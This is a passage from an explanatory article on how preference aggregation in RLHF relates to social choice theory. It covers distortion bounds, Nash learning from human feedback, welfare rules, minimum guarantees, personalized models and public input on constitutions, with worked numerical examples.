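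Gölz and colleagues use populations like this one to prove a limit. When there are many possible answers and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η).

For large η this is about η/2. RLHF does worse. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, it always gives the Borda rule's winner. Its worst-case distortion is at least about η when η is large, and never more than the square of the limit above.

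| η | Chance of picking the worst answer over the best | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more accurate, because accurate people reveal less about how strongly they feel. These figures are worst cases and don't predict what a typical chatbot loses.

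### What the penalty does to RLHF

Developers do use a penalty, and it can make RLHF much worse. In a simplified version of an example from Gölz and colleagues, a chatbot has three possible answers. For 96% of people, A is worth 0.22, B is worth 0 and C is worth 1. The other 4% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0.

Suppose C appears in the comparisons several hundred times as often as A or B, so the rewards of A and B depend almost entirely on how they do against C. Both usually lose to it, but B wins 4.9% of the time, because a few people are enthusiastic about it, and A wins 4.6%, so B gets the higher reward. This matters when the chatbot can't just give C. If the base model almost never gives C, the penalty keeps it rare, and training can only move the chatbot between A and B. It moves towards B, which is worth 0.04 on average, and away from A, which is worth 0.21.

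In this example, people get about a fifth of what they could have had. Gölz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the ratio of what people could have had to what they get grows exponentially with η. If the developer chooses which answers to pair in a more complicated way, this ratio has no upper limit.

The example works only if the comparisons cover answers very different from the base model's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when developers draw the comparisons from the base model itself, which seems a fairer test of ordinary practice. Haghtalab and co-writers have since described RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the title of a follow-up, which Halpern and colleagues list.

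The same arithmetic matters for public rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score fitted to all users' votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top model on such a ranking may be considerably less useful to the average user than one further down. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns them because the ranking depends on which models the site pairs.

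### Training as a game between two players

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the lowest distortion in the table. It uses no reward model and treats the comparisons as a game. Two players each secretly choose an answer, and the player whose answer more annotators prefer wins the difference between the two vote shares. Players may also choose at random, with any probabilities. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities that at least breaks even, on average, against any choice by the other player.

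If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, a player should always choose it. In a cycle, no answer beats all the others. In the earlier cycle with three equal groups, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by two thirds to one third, so a player who always chose A would lose to an opponent who always chose C. The only strategy that no opponent can beat on average is to choose at random, giving each answer a one-third chance.

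RLHF would not change how often the base model gives each answer here. If the base model gave A 90% of the time, Nash learning without a penalty would reduce that to one third of the time.

The lottery is more surprising when the groups differ in size. Suppose 45% of annotators rank A > B > C, 30% rank B > C > A, and 25% rank C > A > B. The table shows how many percentage points each answer wins or loses by.

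| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +40 | −10 |
| B | −40 | – | +50 |
| C | +10 | −50 | – |

The maximal lottery gives A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%. Against this mix, an opponent who always plays A gains 0.1 × 40 when the lottery picks B and loses 0.4 × 10 when it picks C, so they break even on average. An opponent who always plays B or always plays C also breaks even. The Borda rule would rank A first and C last, but the maximal lottery gives C 40% because C is the only answer that beats A.

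For a language model, the players are whole policies, and developers look for the balance point by training the model against earlier versions of itself. The penalty for moving away from the base model applies to both players.

The proof of the guarantee is short. Take η to be 4.6 again. The Bradley–Terry curve is steepest when two answers are equally good, and it flattens as the gap grows. If somebody values x more than y by d, then x's chance of winning exceeds one half by at least 0.49 × d and at most 1.15 × d. It follows that, for every person,

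P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ 1.15 × u(x) − 0.49 × u(y).

The right-hand side is a weighted difference, so the same inequality holds for averages over the population. Let x be the answer that Nash learning gives and y the answer from the best possible policy. Nash learning wins at least half the time on average against any rival, so the left-hand side can't be negative. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1.15/0.49, or 2.34, times that of Nash learning. This argument doesn't depend on how the developer picked the pairs or on the base model, so the penalty doesn't weaken the bound.

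Nash learning has a good worst case, but it isn't always the better choice. If annotators never make mistakes, Nash learning selects the answer that encourages the novelist because the majority prefers it, while the Borda rule selects the compromise, which has a higher average value. Halpern and colleagues add that exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can. When majority preferences form a cycle, two users with the same question may also get opposite advice for reasons unrelated to them.

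### Averages, the worst-off, and the product

Distortion compares average utilities, so a method can have a perfect score and still leave a minority with nothing. Some designers prefer to maximise the utility of whoever is worst off (*max-min*), and others maximise the product of everybody's utilities (*Nash welfare*). With two equally large groups and three possible models, a different model can be best under each of the three aims: average utility, max-min and Nash welfare.

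| | First group | Second group | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10 | 1 | **11** | 1 | 10 |
| Model Y | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | **21** |
| Model Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |

Moving from Y to Z takes 3 from the first group and gives 1 to the second. Under max-min, this trade would be an improvement even if it took far more from the first group, as long as that group kept more than 3. The product depends on proportional changes instead. Moving from X to Y reduces what the first group gets by 30% and triples what the second group gets.

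The rules also differ in whether their choices depend on the units each group uses. If the second group multiplied all its numbers by ten, the sum would switch from X to Z and the minimum would switch from Z to X. The product would still pick Y, for the same reason that Alice's exaggeration about the cake did not change the outcome of Nash's bargaining solution. But the product requires a meaningful zero, because adding 10 to each of the second group's numbers would make it pick X. The same addition would not change the sum's choice.

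All three choices are Pareto optimal, so each also maximises some weighted sum. A designer who gave the second group between 60% and 75% of the weight would choose Y, and one who gave it more than 75% would choose Z. Choosing by max-min or the product therefore still amounts to weighting the groups, but the weights depend on how each group fares, whereas in Harsanyi's rule they are fixed beforehand.

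### A guaranteed minimum for everyone

A designer can also maximise the sum but require that no group falls below some level. If each group must get at least 3, Y has the highest remaining sum. Raising the requirement to 4 leaves only Z.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this for a whole AI system rather than for three ready-made options. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the system repeatedly chooses between two options. They summarise a system by its *impact*, a list of numbers that measure how much its choices favour each feature compared with choosing at random.

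Suppose a system that allocates kidneys has an impact of 3 on the recipient's youth and 1 on time spent waiting. If Alice gives youth a weight of 2 and waiting a weight of 1, the system is worth 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 to her. If Bob's weights are −1 and 2, it is worth −1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1 to him, so he would prefer a coin toss.

The possible impacts form a convex shape, like the graph of policies in Critch and Russell's proof. Requiring a minimum for Bob cuts a slice off this shape along a straight edge, and finding the best remaining point is a routine calculation. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the answer is again a weighted sum, in which anybody who would otherwise fall below the minimum gets extra weight. Bob therefore gains weight here for being badly served, rather than for predicting well as in Critch and Russell's theorem. Max-min is the special case in which the designer sets the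 highest minimum that can be met for everybody at once.

The tests used real choices about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data were worse off than under random choice when the system maximised the plain average of everyone's welfare, and the same happened with RLHF. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare prevented this, but higher minimums lowered average welfare more. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people, which greatly reduced everyone else's welfare.

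The same analysis describes RLHF in another way. Suppose the trained system picks between two answers with the probabilities its reward model predicts, and faces the same mix of questions as the annotators did. Its impact is then the same as if it drew one annotator at random for each question and did what that person would do. People who label more questions are more likely to be drawn, which also explains why they have more influence.

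Choosing a person at random removes any reason to lie, but it can select options that do far more harm than good. If nine people would each gain 1 from an option and the tenth would lose 100, the system picks that option 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the distortion of this rule has no upper limit. This result is not directly comparable with the figures from Gölz and colleagues, because Wojtowicz and colleagues count only the gain over random choice, which can be close to zero or negative. In their four datasets the loss was limited, since few people had such extreme and unusual preferences.

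### What better questions would buy

To protect whoever is worst off, a designer has to know who that is, and one comparison per person can't show it. Suppose answer Y is worth 2 to everybody, while Z is worth 3 to half of the population and 1 to the other half. Half of the annotators then prefer Y and half prefer Z. If Y and Z swapped values, the labels would look the same. Both the minimum and the product are higher for the answer worth 2 to everybody, but the designer can't tell from the labels which answer that is.

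*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that no method that minimises a total loss, as RLHF does, can reliably estimate how much people's preferences vary without knowing who gave which label. Adding more annotators wouldn't change this. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes a similar argument about anonymous two-way choices and concludes that a better estimator can't recover distinctions missing from the data.

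Developers could instead ask each person for more than one comparison. In the recipe example, suppose everyone compares A with B and then A with C. The people who avoid gluten almost always pick A both times, and about 31% of people overall pick A twice. If the answers were coin tosses, only 25% would. Developers can therefore identify A by looking at each person's answers together, even though each comparison on its own still looks like a coin toss.

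Halpern and colleagues survey proofs that two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences in a population, if utilities depend on known features in a simple way and some further conditions hold. The developer can then choose to maximize the minimum utility, the product of utilities or any other combination. Other work shows a similar result when each person picks the best of three answers.

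Collecting this information isn't enough if the training method doesn't use it. Gölz and colleagues show that, however many comparisons each person makes, their limit still applies to any method that never favours an answer that loses every majority vote. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries are both such methods. If slightly fewer people avoided gluten, A would lose narrowly to every other recipe, so neither rule would choose it.

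Simpler questions can help too. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* discusses asking the same person twice and letting people decline to choose. Suppose annotators split evenly between two answers. If they are all indifferent, they will contradict themselves about half the time when asked again. If they form two camps that are each 99% reliable, they will repeat their choice 98% of the time. Asking twice only works if people judge afresh, and many will remember their first answer. Letting people decline avoids that problem, though some annotators may do so to save effort. Halpern and colleagues also mention measuring how long people take to answer, since quick choices may indicate strong preferences.

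### Different models for different people

A chatbot that talks to people separately can give them different answers. In the first version of the novelist's story, 60% of people valued encouragement at 10, and 40% valued the pros and cons at 10. The developer can vary the answers in several ways.

| What the chatbot does | Average value |
|---|---|
| always encourages | 6 |
| encourages 60% of users, chosen at random | 7.4 |
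| always gives the pros and cons | 9.4 |
| gives each user the answer that person prefers | 10 |

The second row is a *proportional* mixture, which reproduces the range of opinion in the population. It does worse than the compromise here because many users get the answer meant for somebody else. Halpern and colleagues suggest that such mixtures may be most valuable for creative work, where repeating a few popular answers is itself a problem. Some of them have built a proportional method, which trains a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the annotators' split on each pair. The developer doesn't have to sort people into groups first.

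Matching each user's preferences works best, but only if the developer can tell what each user wants. A common approach is to sort annotators into groups and train a reward model for each group. But people belong to many groups, and ten overlapping groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, most of which would contain too few people to learn from.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this by training one policy that takes all of a user's groups into account. Each group has a recommended mix of answers and a weight, and a user gets the weighted average of their groups' mixes. When that user compares two answers, the algorithm updates those groups with multiplicative weights, the method used earlier to decide whose weather forecasts to trust. A group gains influence over what its members see when its recommendations suit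 them better than the current policy does.

Brodkey and colleagues prove that every group eventually gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. The number of people needed rises slowly with the number of groups, but a small group takes longer to reach the guarantee because the algorithm gets data from fewer of its members. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the limit on moving away from the base model allows it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

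The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They gave the algorithm one simulated comparison per person and used other people's ratings to judge the result. They looked at six overlapping groups, including coffee experts, parents and people who work from home.

| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Group method | 1.08 |
| Coffees served at random | 1.12 |
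| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised the average for the whole population, but it left some groups worse off than if their coffee had been chosen at random. A second test used six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of them wrong. A language model rated the answers while playing various characters. The group method scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36, and the random policy 1.74, partly because the random policy kept giving the wrong answers.

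These are small, exploratory tests. The researchers picked the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, and neither test involved training a language model.

Halpern and colleagues warn that personal answers may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. Personal answers also don't help with decisions that people have to share, such as which patient should get a kidney or where Alice and Bob should eat lunch together.

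### Giving experts more weight

None of these rules gives extra weight to people who know more. A developer could easily add that weight, for instance by hiring doctors to compare medical answers, but it would be difficult to limit the doctors' influence to medicine.

One family of rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, *voting by issues*, would allow this. Each question has its own vote. People vote for the side they prefer, regardless of how strongly they prefer it, and extra votes for an option never make the system less likely to choose it. If people's utilities are weighted sums of known features and the designer fixes the voting rule in advance, nobody can gain by voting dishonestly. The rule can differ between questions, so a designer could give people with a good record more votes on whether a remedy shortens colds, and give everybody one vote on which poem is better. Bob could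 then lose influence over medical facts and keep all of it over poetry, which Critch and Russell's theorem doesn't allow.

Many questions mix facts with values, as the comparison of answers about cold remedies did. Giving doctors more votes on that pair also gives them more say over style. The developer could instead ask separately which answer is more accurate and which one people would prefer if both were equally accurate. That takes more of the annotators' time, but it lets the developer give experts more weight on the first question and count everyone equally on the second.

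### Asking the public for principles

Developers can also ask people about general principles before asking them to compare answers. *Collective Constitutional AI*, which Saffron Huang and colleagues presented in 2024, takes public input on a model's constitution, the written principles it uses to judge answers. The Habermas Machine, whose statements Nasipuri and colleagues used to test reward models, is designed to find common ground in smaller groups.

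People who write principles together have to agree on general rules rather than on individual cases. Two people who disagree about whether the novelist should quit her job may both accept that a chatbot should be honest and should respect people's choices. But Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is also made by combining people's preferences, so Arrow's theorem and the problem of near-duplicates still apply. For example, if many participants submit versions of the same principle, somebody has to decide whether it counts once or many times.

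Principles can also conflict when a model applies them. Honesty may be a reason to tell the novelist that few first novels sell, while respect for her choice may be a reason to encourage her. Whoever trains the model then decides how to settle the conflict, or leaves it to the model's judgement, and the participants may never learn which principle took priority. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave a similar question open about their weights and minimum guarantees. They can calculate how each setting would affect each person, but they describe who should choose the settings as a question of governance that their mathematics does not address.
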